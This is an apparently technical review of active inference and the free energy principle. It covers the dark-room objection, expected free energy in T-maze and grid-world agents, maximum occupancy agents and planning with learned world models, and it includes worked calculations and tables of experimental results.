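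Filan asks why people want such different things if they all have the same few priors. Kulveit answers that they learn from different experiences. Someone who grows up somewhere unstable learns different priors about risk, and language and culture give people further models of the world to learn from. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) similarly describes a small set of wants durably controlling a much larger cognitive system, and recommends this as a lesson for AI safety.

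Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, describe the same process in terms of precision. Some homeostatic predictions have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or socially, as when children adopt their parents' expectations. The paper says there is no fixed hierarchy among these predictions, and mentions hunger strikers. If a learned belief can outweigh hunger for weeks, then the bodily prior is "fixed" only in the sense that it does not change, and other predictions can still override it.

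Kulveit calls the term "fixed prior" a "super unfortunate choice of terminology", because "prior" normally means something else. This is a good objection, since the word makes it easy to confuse targets with forecasts, and using it prejudges the dispute over whether desires are beliefs. The evolutionary account remains a guess, as Kulveit says. It explains how a small genome could give rise to many goals, but the jacket example would work equally well if the older system sent the brain a reward for warmth.

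### The dark-room objection

An agent that has to reduce prediction error might find easier ways to do so than shivering. Filan asks why someone who expects to see a cup in their hand couldn't look at a picture of one instead. The dark-room objection applies this worry to the whole theory. If agents avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there?

Friston and colleagues had already touched on the problem in an early paper on active inference, published in 2009. They conceded that sampling the world to confirm one's expectations may seem to rule out exploration, and suggested that agents could search at random for sensations that fit. The best-known reply is *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The format comes from the opening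 of Arthur Eddington's 1920 book on relativity.

Surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states this formally by distinguishing H[S], the entropy of the states an agent passes through, from H[S|m], the long-run surprise of those states under the agent's model m. A dark room makes H[S] very low but can make H[S|m] very high.

A person's model might give a probability of 0.01 to sitting in a dark room and divide the remaining 0.99 equally among eating, working, talking and sleeping. If the person stays in the dark room, the entropy of their states is zero, but their surprise at each moment is −log 0.01, or 4.61. If they divide their time equally among the other four activities, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the average surprise falls to 1.40. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.9 would have a surprise of only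 0.11 in the same room. Lundh quotes the 2012 paper's remark that "Dark-Room agents do exist", which refers to animals that evolved to live in caves.

Some defenders add a reply based on curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that minimising prediction error over the long term calls for exploratory actions, which lead agents out of dark rooms. Lundh quotes Friston and co-authors making a similar point, that the first thing anyone does on entering a dark room is turn on the light, because that resolves uncertainty. This explains turning on the light better than it explains leaving the room. Once the light is on and the person has looked around, they have little more to learn from an empty room.

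Sun and Firestone (2020) doubt that curiosity explains everything people do. They mention dancing, riding rollercoasters, giving to charity and reading poetry, and observe that people sometimes seek surprise for the thrill. Van de Cruys and colleagues replied by appealing to optimism. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone summarise the reply as saying that agents predict favourable outcomes, such as full bellies and stable blood sugar, and then act to make the predictions come true.

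The difficulty is that the explanation now depends entirely on the fixed priors. People leave the dark room because their model predicts that they will be elsewhere, and cave animals stay because their model predicts that they will be in the dark. Both minimise surprise, so minimising surprise cannot explain the difference. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* endorses the reply but shows this dependence clearly. An agent at the minimum of free energy simply has an accurate picture of the world, unless the modeller adds preferences, in which case the minimum also involves getting what the agent values.

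Sims treats the dark-room problem as several related worries, one of which is whether the theory has any substantive empirical content. Klein makes the related complaint that a theory could fit everything people do and still be wrong about how brains, with their tight limits on space, speed and energy, produce motivation. Klein compares this to linguistics, where two theories of syntax may fit the same sentences even though one of them is wrong about how speakers produce language.

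How serious this problem is depends on whether anyone can identify the prior without looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Physiologists can do this for body temperature. They can find the temperature at which a person starts to shiver in a cold bath and use it to predict what the same person will do on a mountain. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a prior that favours rollercoasters, and inferring that prior from the fact that people ride rollercoasters does not explain why they ride them. Friston, Thornton and Clark partly accept this point when they write that the principle must be "unpacked carefully in each sphere of its application" and call that the real challenge.

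### Maximising the chance of staying in range

Minimising free energy may not be the best way to keep a variable such as temperature within range. *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control* (Moreno-Bote, 2026) starts from the aim that the free energy principle gives an agent, which is to make the desired observations as probable as possible. The usual method maximises the negative of the free energy, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, rather than the probability itself.

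Moreno-Bote instead treats the problem as controlling a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state produces an observation at each step and each state depends only on the one before. The agent picks the policy that makes the desired observations most probable. Moreno-Bote compares this approach with control as inference and with the variational method, and shows that maximising this probability directly solves the original homeostatic problem better than maximising the bound.

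Using a bound can lead an agent to choose the worse plan. Suppose one plan is equally likely to lead the swimmer to good shelter, where the chance of staying at 37 °C is 90%, or to poor shelter, where it is 1%. Another plan gives a 30% chance whatever happens. The first plan is better because it succeeds 45.5% of the time. But if the trial distribution has to match where each plan leads, the bound is the average logarithm of the chance of staying at 37 °C, which is −2.36 for the first plan and −1.20 for the second. An agent that used the bound would therefore choose the second plan, and its chance of success would fall by about a third.

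### Agents with no preferences

The maximum occupancy principle removes the preference distribution. Agents that follow it act to keep as many future paths of actions and states open as possible, as measured by the entropy of those paths. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared these agents with active inference agents in a world where food was uncertain.

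The world was a grid of 25 cells with a food source in each of two opposite corners. At each step, an agent could move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it was. It could store up to 30 units of energy and used one per step. It gained 15 units when it reached a source that had food, and it died if it ran out of energy. Each source had a 20% chance per step of switching between full and empty, and an agent could see whether a source had food only when standing on it. Both kinds of agent formed beliefs about the food in the same way, using Bayes' rule, but they chose actions differently.

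The active inference agents' preference distribution was uniform over positions and energy levels, except that it gave death a very low probability. Their score also included a penalty for uninformative observations. A number d controlled how strictly they chose the best-scoring action. The maximum occupancy agents had no preferences, and their score in these simulations depended only on the entropy of their actions. A living agent that chose equally among its five actions would gain log 5, or 1.61, on each step. A dead agent could only stay where it was, so it gained nothing.

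The strictest active inference agents, with d = 10, lived for an average of 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of their time standing on one food source. With d = 0.5, they covered most of the grid but lived for only 539 steps. The maximum occupancy agents moved back and forth between the sources when they had plenty of energy and headed more directly for food when they had about 15 units or less. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the maximum occupancy agents with active inference agents of similar lifespan, which had d = 0.8.

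| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from a source | 42% | 22% |

The active inference agents travelled between the sources less often than the maximum occupancy agents, whatever the value of d. A third group of agents followed empowerment, a principle that favours influence over future observations. They also stayed near one source, because they could plan only five steps ahead, too few to take the other source into account.

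These results weaken the curiosity reply to the dark-room objection. Observations were clear only at the food sources, so an active inference agent's score improved by log 2, or 0.69, on every step it stood on one. The term that is supposed to get agents out of dark rooms therefore kept these agents at a food source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect broader exploration in richer worlds, where uncertainty is spread over many things, but they did not test this.

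The behaviour of the active inference agents also depended heavily on how the model treated death. The preference distribution gave death a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote instead used a penalty of 100, equivalent to a probability of 0.37. With no penalty, agents with d below about 2.5 rated being nearly dead above being well fed. With a penalty of 1,382, agents lived far longer but explored little, and their behaviour became almost completely predictable when energy was low. The researchers chose 100 because it let agents both survive and explore. The free energy principle does not specify the penalty, and changing it could make an agent reckless or timid, much as critics of fixed priors would expect.

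Maximum occupancy needs no such number, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not tune any parameters to get the behaviour they observed. But the agent still needs a reason to stay alive. They cite an argument by Alex Kiefer that the two approaches differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit or implicit. In their model, that constraint comes from the rule that dead agents have only one action. Walking into a wall counts as an action even though it changes nothing. If dead agents could also choose among five actions that changed nothing, they would score as highly as living ones, and the agent would have no reason to eat.

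## A rat in a T-shaped maze

The active inference agents in the food simulation were penalized for uninformative observations. This penalty is part of expected free energy, the score that active inference assigns to plans. Researchers usually explain the score with a simpler task, in which a rat starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm contains food, the other contains a punishment, and a cue in the stem shows which is which. The rat can guess an arm immediately or use a move to look at the cue first.

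*Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2018) describes a standard version with four locations: the start, the cue and the two arms. The rat sees a blue or green signal at both the start and the cue, but the color is random at the start and reveals where the food is at the cue. The rat makes two moves and cannot leave an arm once it has entered. This leaves ten plans. In four, the rat first waits at the start; in another four, it first visits the cue; and in the other two, it goes straight to an arm and stays there.

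In the calculations below, the correct arm gives food 90% of the time and a punishment 10% of the time, and the wrong arm does the reverse. In Parr and Friston's version, the rat finds nothing instead of a punishment, and dislikes finding nothing. The rat always knows its location and is uncertain only about which arm is correct. It initially gives each arm a 50% chance.

### Two ways to write the score

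For one future step, the expected free energy of a plan π is

G(π) = E[log q(s|π) − log p̃(o, s)]

Here q(s|π) is the agent's prediction of the state under the plan π, and p̃(o, s) is a model biased towards what the agent wants. E averages over the states and observations the agent predicts. A lower score is better.

Suppose the agent's preferences concern observations, so that p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) p̃(s|o). Adding and subtracting log q(s|o, π), the posterior the agent would hold after seeing o, splits the score into three parts:

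G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o, π)‖q(s|π))] + E[KL(q(s|o, π)‖p̃(s|o))]

The first part is the cross-entropy between the predicted observations and the preferred ones. The middle part is the information gain, the average distance that the agent's beliefs will move when it sees the result. The last part is the gap between the agent's posterior and the posterior in the biased model. The usual approximation sets this gap to zero. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe it as assuming that the agent's inference will succeed. What remains is

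G(π) ≈ −(expected log-preference) − (information gain)

Bayes' rule turns this into the other common form. It implies that the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the average entropy of observations once the state is known. Substituting this gives

G(π) ≈ KL(q(o|π)‖p̃(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

The KL divergence in this formula is the plan's risk, and the average entropy is its ambiguity. Some modellers define preferences over states instead. G(π) is then exactly the risk over states plus the ambiguity, and only rewriting it in terms of preference and information gain requires the approximation.

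The risk term is the KL matching from the three-outcome example, which made an agent prefer a gamble to any of its prizes. The ambiguity term removes much of this preference. If the agent knows the odds of a coin toss and no hidden state determines the result, the toss raises ambiguity by as much as it lowers risk. The score therefore rewards unpredictable observations only as far as they reveal something about the state. The modeller can restore the preference by describing the coin as a hidden state that the toss reveals.

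### Scoring the first two moves

Let the log-preferences be +2 for food, −2 for a punishment and 0 for each of the two coloured signals. These are unnormalised, because their exponentials add up to 9.524, not 1. Normalising them subtracts 2.254 from each, which raises every plan's score by the same amount.

A guess is equally likely to end in food or punishment, so its expected log-preference is 0, the same as for the cue. After seeing the cue, the rat knows which arm is correct, so the cue's information gain is log 2, or 0.693 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and 0.693 nats is one bit.) Finding food in the left arm raises the probability that left is correct from 50% to 90%, and a punishment there lowers it to 10%, so the information gain from a guess is 0.368 nats either way.

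| First move | Expected log-preference | Information gain | Unnormalised score | Risk | Ambiguity | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 1.561 | 0 | 1.561 |
| Guess an arm | 0 | 0.368 | −0.368 | 1.561 | 0.325 | 1.886 |
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.561 | 0.693 | 2.254 |

Moving to the cue is the best choice in both forms. In the risk and ambiguity form, the three moves have equal risk and differ only in ambiguity, which is lower when the next observation depends more reliably on where the food is.

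Once the rat has seen the cue, it has nothing left to learn. The correct arm now has an expected log-preference of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, compared with −1.6 for the wrong arm and 0 for staying put, so the rat goes to the correct arm. The switch from exploring to exploiting needs no separate rule, because there is no more information to gain once the uncertainty is resolved.

### From scores to probabilities

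Active inference gives every plan a probability and does not simply select the best one. The agent chooses a distribution q(π) that minimises

Σ q(π) [G(π) + log q(π)]

The G term favours plans with low scores, and the log term favours spreading probability over many plans. The sum equals a constant plus the KL divergence from q(π) to the softmax of the negative scores, so it is smallest when

q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

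This is the same conversion that turned utilities into a preference distribution. If the agent has habits, a prior over plans multiplies each exponential.

If the rat samples its first move from the softmax, it has a 34% chance of going to the cue, 25% for each arm and 17% for waiting. After the cue, the probabilities are 69% for the correct arm, 3% for the wrong arm, and 14% each for the cue and the start. Modellers can make the behaviour more decisive by multiplying all the scores by a constant above one, or by having the rat always take the most probable action.

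### Fixed sequences and plans that react

The usual method scores each plan as a fixed sequence of moves and adds up the scores of its steps. It evaluates every step from the beliefs the agent would hold without any new observations. In the maze, "cue, then left" is credited with 0.693 + 0.368 = 1.061 nats of information. Its expected log-preference is 0 because the rat does not yet know whether left is correct. "Cue, then stay at the cue" is credited with 0.693 nats twice, or 1.386, although the rat would learn nothing from a second look. Going to the cue and staying there has the lowest score of the ten plans, and lower scores are better.

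Parr and Friston's simulation shows the same pattern. At the first time step, their agent expected to remain at the cue. It still collected the reward, because it planned again after seeing the signal.

Replanning does not always make up for scoring fixed sequences. Suppose the punishment is milder, with a log-preference of −1. A guess then has an expected log-preference of 0.5, and adding its information gain brings its score to 0.868, compared with 0.693 for the cue. Over two moves, guessing and staying in the arm scores 1.736, while the best sequence that starts with the cue scores 1.561. The rat therefore guesses and never reaches the point where replanning would help.

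A planner that can represent "look at the cue, then go to the arm it indicates" does better. With the milder punishment, it scores this plan at 2.393, the sum of 0.693 for the information and 1.7 for the second move. With the original preferences, it would visit the cue even without the information term, because following the cue has an expected log-preference of 1.6, compared with 0 for guessing.

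In 2021, Friston and colleagues developed a method of this kind called sophisticated inference, which searches a tree of possible observations and the beliefs that would follow from them. These trees grow quickly with the number of steps, which is one reason researchers have looked for other ways to minimise expected free energy.

### Whether the score follows from minimising free energy

Parr and Friston summarise the usual argument for expected free energy as a *reductio ad absurdum*. If an agent's actions fulfil its prior beliefs and also minimise free energy, the only tenable prior belief about its plans is that they will minimise future free energy. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise defines expected free energy as the cumulative variational free energy that an agent expects if it follows a plan.

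Millidge and colleagues argue that this is the free energy of the future in name only. Variational free energy compares the agent's beliefs *after* an observation with its model. The formula for G(π) uses q(s|π), the prediction from *before* the observation. Keeping the later beliefs gives a different quantity, which they call the free energy of the future:

E[log q(s|o, π) − log p̃(o, s)] = G(π) + information gain

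So expected free energy is this more natural extension minus the information gain. On their account, the drive to explore comes from how the score is defined and does not follow from minimising free energy.

Their other argument is that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise, just as variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Expected free energy is lower than expected surprise when the agent's inference is accurate, and an agent can reduce it by gathering information without making its observations any less surprising. For the visit to the cue, the expected surprise is 2.254 and the expected free energy is 1.561.

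Millidge and colleagues proposed replacing expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future. This is the KL divergence from the agent's unbiased predictions of states and observations to its biased model of them, KL(q(o, s|π)‖p̃(o, s)). It reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made the observation, so one formula can cover both perception and planning. Both scores contain the same information gain, and they concluded that agents using either one would explore in the same way.

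The maze is a counterexample, at least for the first move:

| First move | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue | 1.561 | 2.254 | 1.561 |
| Guess an arm | 1.886 | 2.254 | 1.561 |
| Wait at the start | 2.254 | 2.254 | 1.561 |

Neither alternative gives the rat a reason to visit the cue. Millidge and colleagues describe the free energy of the future as discouraging exploration because it penalizes information gain. In the maze, an equal improvement in accuracy offsets this penalty, leaving only the cross-entropy. They note that their replacement has an additional term that rewards unpredictable observations. This term gives the random signal at the start as much value as the cue gets for its information. When preferences concern observations, their replacement reduces to risk.

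This does not make the original derivation valid. Millidge and colleagues object to the claim that the free energy principle requires expected free energy, not to its use as a score. They suspect that a principled account of exploration needs a model of several connected time steps, in which the agent gathers information now to use later. The planner that follows the cue uses such a model.

### Putting future observations into the model

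Parr and Friston had already tried in 2018 to describe planning and perception with one formula, the generalised free energy. It treats future observations as hidden states until they occur. It also makes preferences part of the generative model itself, whereas before they had affected only the prior over plans. The formula reduces to variational free energy for past observations, and for future ones it equals the sum of risk, ambiguity and a complexity term, which measures how far the agent's predictions depart from what its model of the dynamics implies.

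In the T-maze, agents with the old and new formulas behaved almost identically, looking at the cue and then going to the reward. But at the first step, the new agent expected to end up in one of the potentially rewarding arms, while the old one expected to stay at the cue. Parr and Friston call this an optimistic distortion, since preferences about the distant future influence beliefs about every earlier step. The complexity cost limits the distortion by penalising plans that need a lot of it.

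The information-seeking part still depends on a choice in the definition. The formula averages over states and observations jointly but measures their entropies separately. Parr and Friston note that this mismatch produces the epistemic terms, and that treating states and observations as independent throughout would give ordinary inference with missing data. A critic could therefore still object that the definition builds in the curiosity.

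### Adding priors that favour information

Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), of Eindhoven University of Technology, took a different approach in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*. They pointed out that expected free energy scores sequences of actions, whereas variational inference needs an objective defined over beliefs. They built on a 2025 proposal by De Vries and colleagues to change the generative model and leave variational free energy as it is.

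Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, give the developed version. They multiply the model by a preference distribution and three "epistemic priors", written e here, where θ stands for fixed but unknown features of the environment:

e(π) ∝ exp(H[q(s|π)])

e(s) ∝ exp(−E[H[q(o|s, θ)]])

e(o, s) ∝ exp(KL(q(θ|o, s)‖q(θ|s)))

The prior on plans favours those that keep many future states open. The prior on states favours places where observations are predictable. The prior on observations and states favours experiences that teach the agent about θ, which the paper calls novelty. With these priors, the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the plans, plus a complexity term and a constant. Minimising this variational free energy produces the softmax over plans, with the complexity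 term included.

The proof is sound, but it settles less of the dispute than the title suggests. It shows that expected free energy can be written as a variational free energy, but not that an agent which minimises free energy must have the priors used in the proof. The group chose those priors to produce this result, as the paper openly says. They are also unusual, because each depends on the posterior that the agent is trying to compute, so the agent has to search for beliefs that are consistent with the priors those beliefs generate.

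This makes it possible to use standard methods of approximate inference. The solution also includes a probability for each action given the state, so the agent can plan how to react to where it ends up. The group tested this in three environments.

Over 200 episodes in a T-maze with five locations, agents using the new method visited the cue and found the reward every time. So did agents using sophisticated inference or the usual scoring of fixed action sequences. Agents using two versions without the epistemic priors never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time.

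The Reactivity Maze distinguishes fixed sequences of moves from reactive plans. An agent that looks at the cue learns which cell is the goal but is then dropped in a random cell, so the right next move depends on where it lands. The agent can also settle for a safe cell worth a third as much as the goal.

| Method | Mean reward | Reached the goal | Visited the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
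| Sophisticated inference | 0.96 | 94% | 100% |
| Expected free energy of fixed sequences | 0.56 | 61% | 66% |
| No epistemic priors, corrected for chance | 0.18 | 17% | 0% |
| No epistemic priors, uncorrected | 0.33 | 0% | 0% |

In the last environment, DoorKey, an agent with a narrow field of view must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. DoorKey has too many states for the standard implementations of the older active inference methods. The agent reached the goal in 89% of episodes whether it had the epistemic priors or only the correction for chance, and it took slightly fewer steps with only the correction.

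### Separating planning from curiosity

That correction deals with a separate problem. Ordinary inference about how to reach a goal can assume good luck as well as good actions, as if the rat could decide that the 90% arm will pay out this time. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, show that a proper planner based on expected free energy needs a correction for this in addition to the epistemic priors. Writing a for actions and F for the free energy of the model with preferences only, their objective is

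F + Σ H[q(aₜ|sₜ₋₁)] + Σ (2H[q(oₜ|sₜ, θ)] − H[q(sₜ|sₜ₋₁, aₜ)] − H[q(oₜ|sₜ)])

The first sum, from a 2024 paper by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, stops the planner from assuming that random outcomes will be favourable. With this sum alone, the agent minimises cross-entropy and so maximises expected reward. The second sum has the same effect as the epistemic priors.

The factor of 2 affects the value of the cue. If the modeller treats the location of the food as a fixed parameter θ and not as part of the state, the cue is credited once for being unambiguous and again for being novel, so its advantage over waiting at the start doubles from 0.693 to 1.386. The corresponding formula in the 2025 paper penalised ambiguity but had no term for novelty, so the theory does not yet give a single value for a piece of information.

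The group compared five methods over 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes and can switch on a scanner that stays on. In RockSample, it can check whether a rock is valuable before collecting it, or leave for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden dangers, and a scan improves its observations for only one step.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
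|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With correction for luck | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With correction for luck and a term for uncertain movement | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full objective | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The method without novelty did well only in Frozen Lake, where scanning makes all later observations less ambiguous. In RockSample, a check gives one noisy reading and is useful only for what it reveals about the rock. Only the full method checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones, while the other methods went straight to the exit.

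These experiments show what each term contributes within this family of methods, but not that an agent needs a built-in preference for information. The reward-only versions could not represent "follow the cue" because the planned actions depended on the agent's state but not on what a cue or a check had revealed. A reward-only planner that tracked its own future beliefs could represent it, but neither study included one. The argument for the information terms is that they may achieve much the same result without a computationally demanding search through future beliefs. However, the entropies in the objective work against each other, so the usual convergence guarantees do not apply, and the group had to adjust a damping setting for each environment. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026), a July follow-up by Nuijten and de Vries, connects the epistemic priors to sophisticated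 planning.

### Planning with a learned model of the world

In all these tasks, the designers gave the agent the structure of its model. In a later paper, *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026), the agent started with random neural networks and had to learn how its world worked while trying to reach a goal.

The experiments used four classic control problems. The agent had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, rock an underpowered car up a hill, swing the tip of a two-jointed arm (the "acrobot") above a line, and swing up a pole attached to a moving cart. The reward was sparse, meaning it was constant everywhere except near the goal, so an agent that had never been near the goal had nothing to guide it there.

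The networks' last layer holds a probability distribution over its weights, which lets the agent calculate how much it would learn from any movement. At each step, the agent simulates 16 trajectories up to 40 steps ahead and adjusts its actions to lower the negative log-preference minus the expected information about the model. It then acts and plans again. It has no value function or learned policy. The preference distribution is proportional to the exponential of the reward, and the log-preference for the goal is about 7 nats higher than for everywhere else.

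Nuijten and de Vries compared the agent with a version without the information terms and with three established methods. PETS plans with a group of learned models, MBPO trains a policy on short simulated experiences, and SAC learns a policy from real experience only. They also gave PETS a bonus for visiting places where its models' predictions differed, and chose the best weight for this bonus on each problem. Each method had ten episodes to learn and was run with ten random seeds. The table gives the average share of the tenth episode that each method spent in the goal region.

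| Problem | Full agent | No information terms | PETS | PETS with bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 0% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 3% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 30% | 8% | 5% |

The column without information terms is the most useful comparison because that agent has the same model and planner as the full one. It did worse than random actions on three problems. When no simulated trajectory reaches the goal, it rates every plan equally and stays near the start. It visited only 0.2% of a grid over the acrobot's possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent. The information terms made no difference on the cart-pole, which needed no deliberate exploration because random movements often swing the light pole through the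 upright position.

As in the T-maze, the agent's curiosity faded once it had learned about its environment. After one episode with the pendulum, the typical information gain was 0.105 nats in places the agent had not visited and 0.038 in places it had. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed about 0.03 nats per step, far less than the preference for the goal.

The mountain car result is weak evidence about control, because a car that passes the hilltop gets stuck in the goal region, so even random actions scored 32%. Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successes, but switched to the share of time after seeing the runs, because random actions met the success criterion for the acrobot in most episodes. By the original count, the full agent succeeded with all ten seeds on every problem, while PETS with its bonus succeeded with three, six, nine and three seeds on the four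 problems. The advantage over PETS depended on the sparse reward. When the reward rose steadily towards the goal, plain PETS performed nearly as well as the full agent on the two problems they tried, the pendulum and the cart-pole. SAC normally needs far more than ten episodes, so its scores are only a reference point.

Nuijten and de Vries show that the scale of the preference distribution acts as an exploration weight, although the abstracts of active inference papers often present the balance between goals and curiosity as automatic. The scale has the same effect in the T-maze. With the milder punishment, the rat preferred a guess to the cue on the first move, by 0.868 to 0.693. Halving both preferences, to +1 and −0.5, reduces the value of the guess to 0.618, so the rat looks at the cue instead. The modeller has to choose this scale, just as someone converting a utility function has to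 choose β.

A fairly wide range of scales worked in these experiments. On the three problems where Nuijten and de Vries varied the scale, the agent succeeded with all six seeds when they multiplied the information terms by anything from 0.1 to 1. At 10, some agents kept exploring instead of staying at the goal, and only four of six succeeded with the pendulum and two of six with the cart-pole. The best bonus weight for PETS ranged from 0 to 10 across the four problems. They expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because the information terms grow with the number of dimensions and the preference does not.

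They call the work a proof of concept. The agent knew the reward function in advance and needed retraining on all its data every 100 steps. No method, including theirs, succeeded on a cart-pole track with walls close to the cart, because the smooth model could not represent collisions. The score also counts the information in a region once for every step the agent plans to spend there. The same fault made the T-maze rat plan to stay at the cue. Nuijten and de Vries expect an agent to explore more efficiently if it scores the information in a whole trajectory together.

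## Agents in a grid world with given or learned preferences

In the T-maze, researchers kept the rat's preferences fixed and compared ways of scoring its plans. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri instead compared four preference distributions in agents that all scored plans by expected free energy.

The world was a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. An agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves and 4⁴ = 256 possible plans. Only the six plans with two moves down and two moves right succeeded. The agent could always see which square it was on, but it had to learn what its moves did. It also kept no record of its actions and had to infer them from the squares it had visited, as described in *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025).

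A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spreads it out, giving more to squares nearer the target. Either kind can refer to the final square throughout the episode or include intermediate goals, a technique called goal shaping. In goal shaping, the preference distribution changes at each time step to mark out a route. The researchers trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

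| Preference distribution | Agents reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | 100% in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Main learning over by about episode 17, occasional failures afterwards |
| Hard, final goal only | Slower improvement, a drop near episode 50, then at least 60% in most episodes |
| Soft, final goal only | The same pattern with a deeper drop |

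Without intermediate goals, agents with soft goals spent 15% of their time on the final square, compared with 14.2% for agents with hard goals. An agent could reach that square only on the last of its five steps, so the maximum was 20%. These figures imply success in about 75% of episodes with soft goals and 71% with hard goals.

### How the risk term favours unfamiliar plans

The researchers found that risk, the KL divergence between predicted and preferred states, was the largest part of the score. If a hard goal gives each of the other eight squares a probability of ε, the risk for a single time step is as follows.

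| ε | Certain to be on the goal | Certain to be on another square | Equally likely to be anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 4.61 | 1.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9.21 | 5.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000 | 13.82 | 10.08 |

The penalty when the agent is certain to miss the goal is −log ε. It grows by 2.30 each time ε falls by a factor of ten, and has no upper limit. The last column describes an agent that predicts it is equally likely to be in any of the nine cells. Its risk is lower than that of an agent certain to miss, partly because it has a one in nine chance of being on the goal, and partly because the KL divergence subtracts the entropy of the prediction, which is log 9, or 2.20.

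This matters because a plan's score adds up the risk of all four moves. If the preference distribution always refers to the final square, even a successful plan misses that square after each of its first three moves. The next table compares a successful plan whose results the agent knows with a plan whose results it does not know at all. The hard goals have ε = 0.0001, and the soft goals give each square a probability proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the target in moves.

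| Preference distribution | Risk of successful plan | Risk of unknown plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | 0.003 | 23.96 |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | 3.55 | 2.09 |
| Hard, final goal only | 27.63 | 23.96 |
| Soft, final goal only | 9.26 | 2.47 |

Only the agent with hard intermediate goals rates the successful plan as less risky. Real agents are never quite so ignorant of an untried plan, but the experiment gave the same pattern. With hard intermediate goals, the lowest-risk plan succeeded. With soft ones, every plan settled at a risk between 2 and 4, and risk did not clearly separate successful plans from failing ones, because an agent certain to be on one square cannot match a distribution spread over several. Without intermediate goals, some failing plans had a lower risk than all six successful ones.

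This also explains the dip near episode 50. For about the first 60 episodes, the agents were learning what their moves did, so their predictions became sharper and the risk of familiar plans rose. Their predictions for plans they had rarely tried were still vague, so those plans had low risk. The probability of wrong moves gradually rose until some agents made them. Trying a failing plan shows the agent where it leads, so the plan loses the advantage of low risk. The agents probably made these mistakes at about the same time because they started with the same model and learned at similar rates.

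Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents added each plan's variational free energy to its score, which penalised plans with vague predictions. They also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step, rather than following the most probable plan. Three of the successful plans start with a move right and three with a move down, so the agents could choose those moves even when a failing plan was the most probable.

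Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore. The score already had separate terms that rewarded novelty, so unfamiliar plans got credit for uncertainty twice. Using cross-entropy instead of the KL divergence would remove the extra credit, which is 4 × log 9 = 8.79 for a completely unknown plan. The successful plan would then rank first in all four rows of the table.

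The researchers suggest soft goals as a way to limit the problem when there are no intermediate goals. The calculation does not support this, because the unknown plan's advantage is larger with the soft goal (6.79) than with the hard one (3.67). Setting ε to one in ten million would remove the advantage. The experimental evidence is mixed, since agents with soft goals had the deeper dip but succeeded slightly more often overall.

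### What intermediate goals cost

Agents with intermediate goals learned less about their world than agents without them, as measured by the KL divergence between each agent's learned model of its moves and the true one. The agents with intermediate goals settled on one route, while the others eventually found all six. Risk explains this too. With ε = 0.0001, each step off the marked route adds 9.21 to the risk, so a hard-goal agent has a strong reason to avoid the other five successful plans, although they work just as well.

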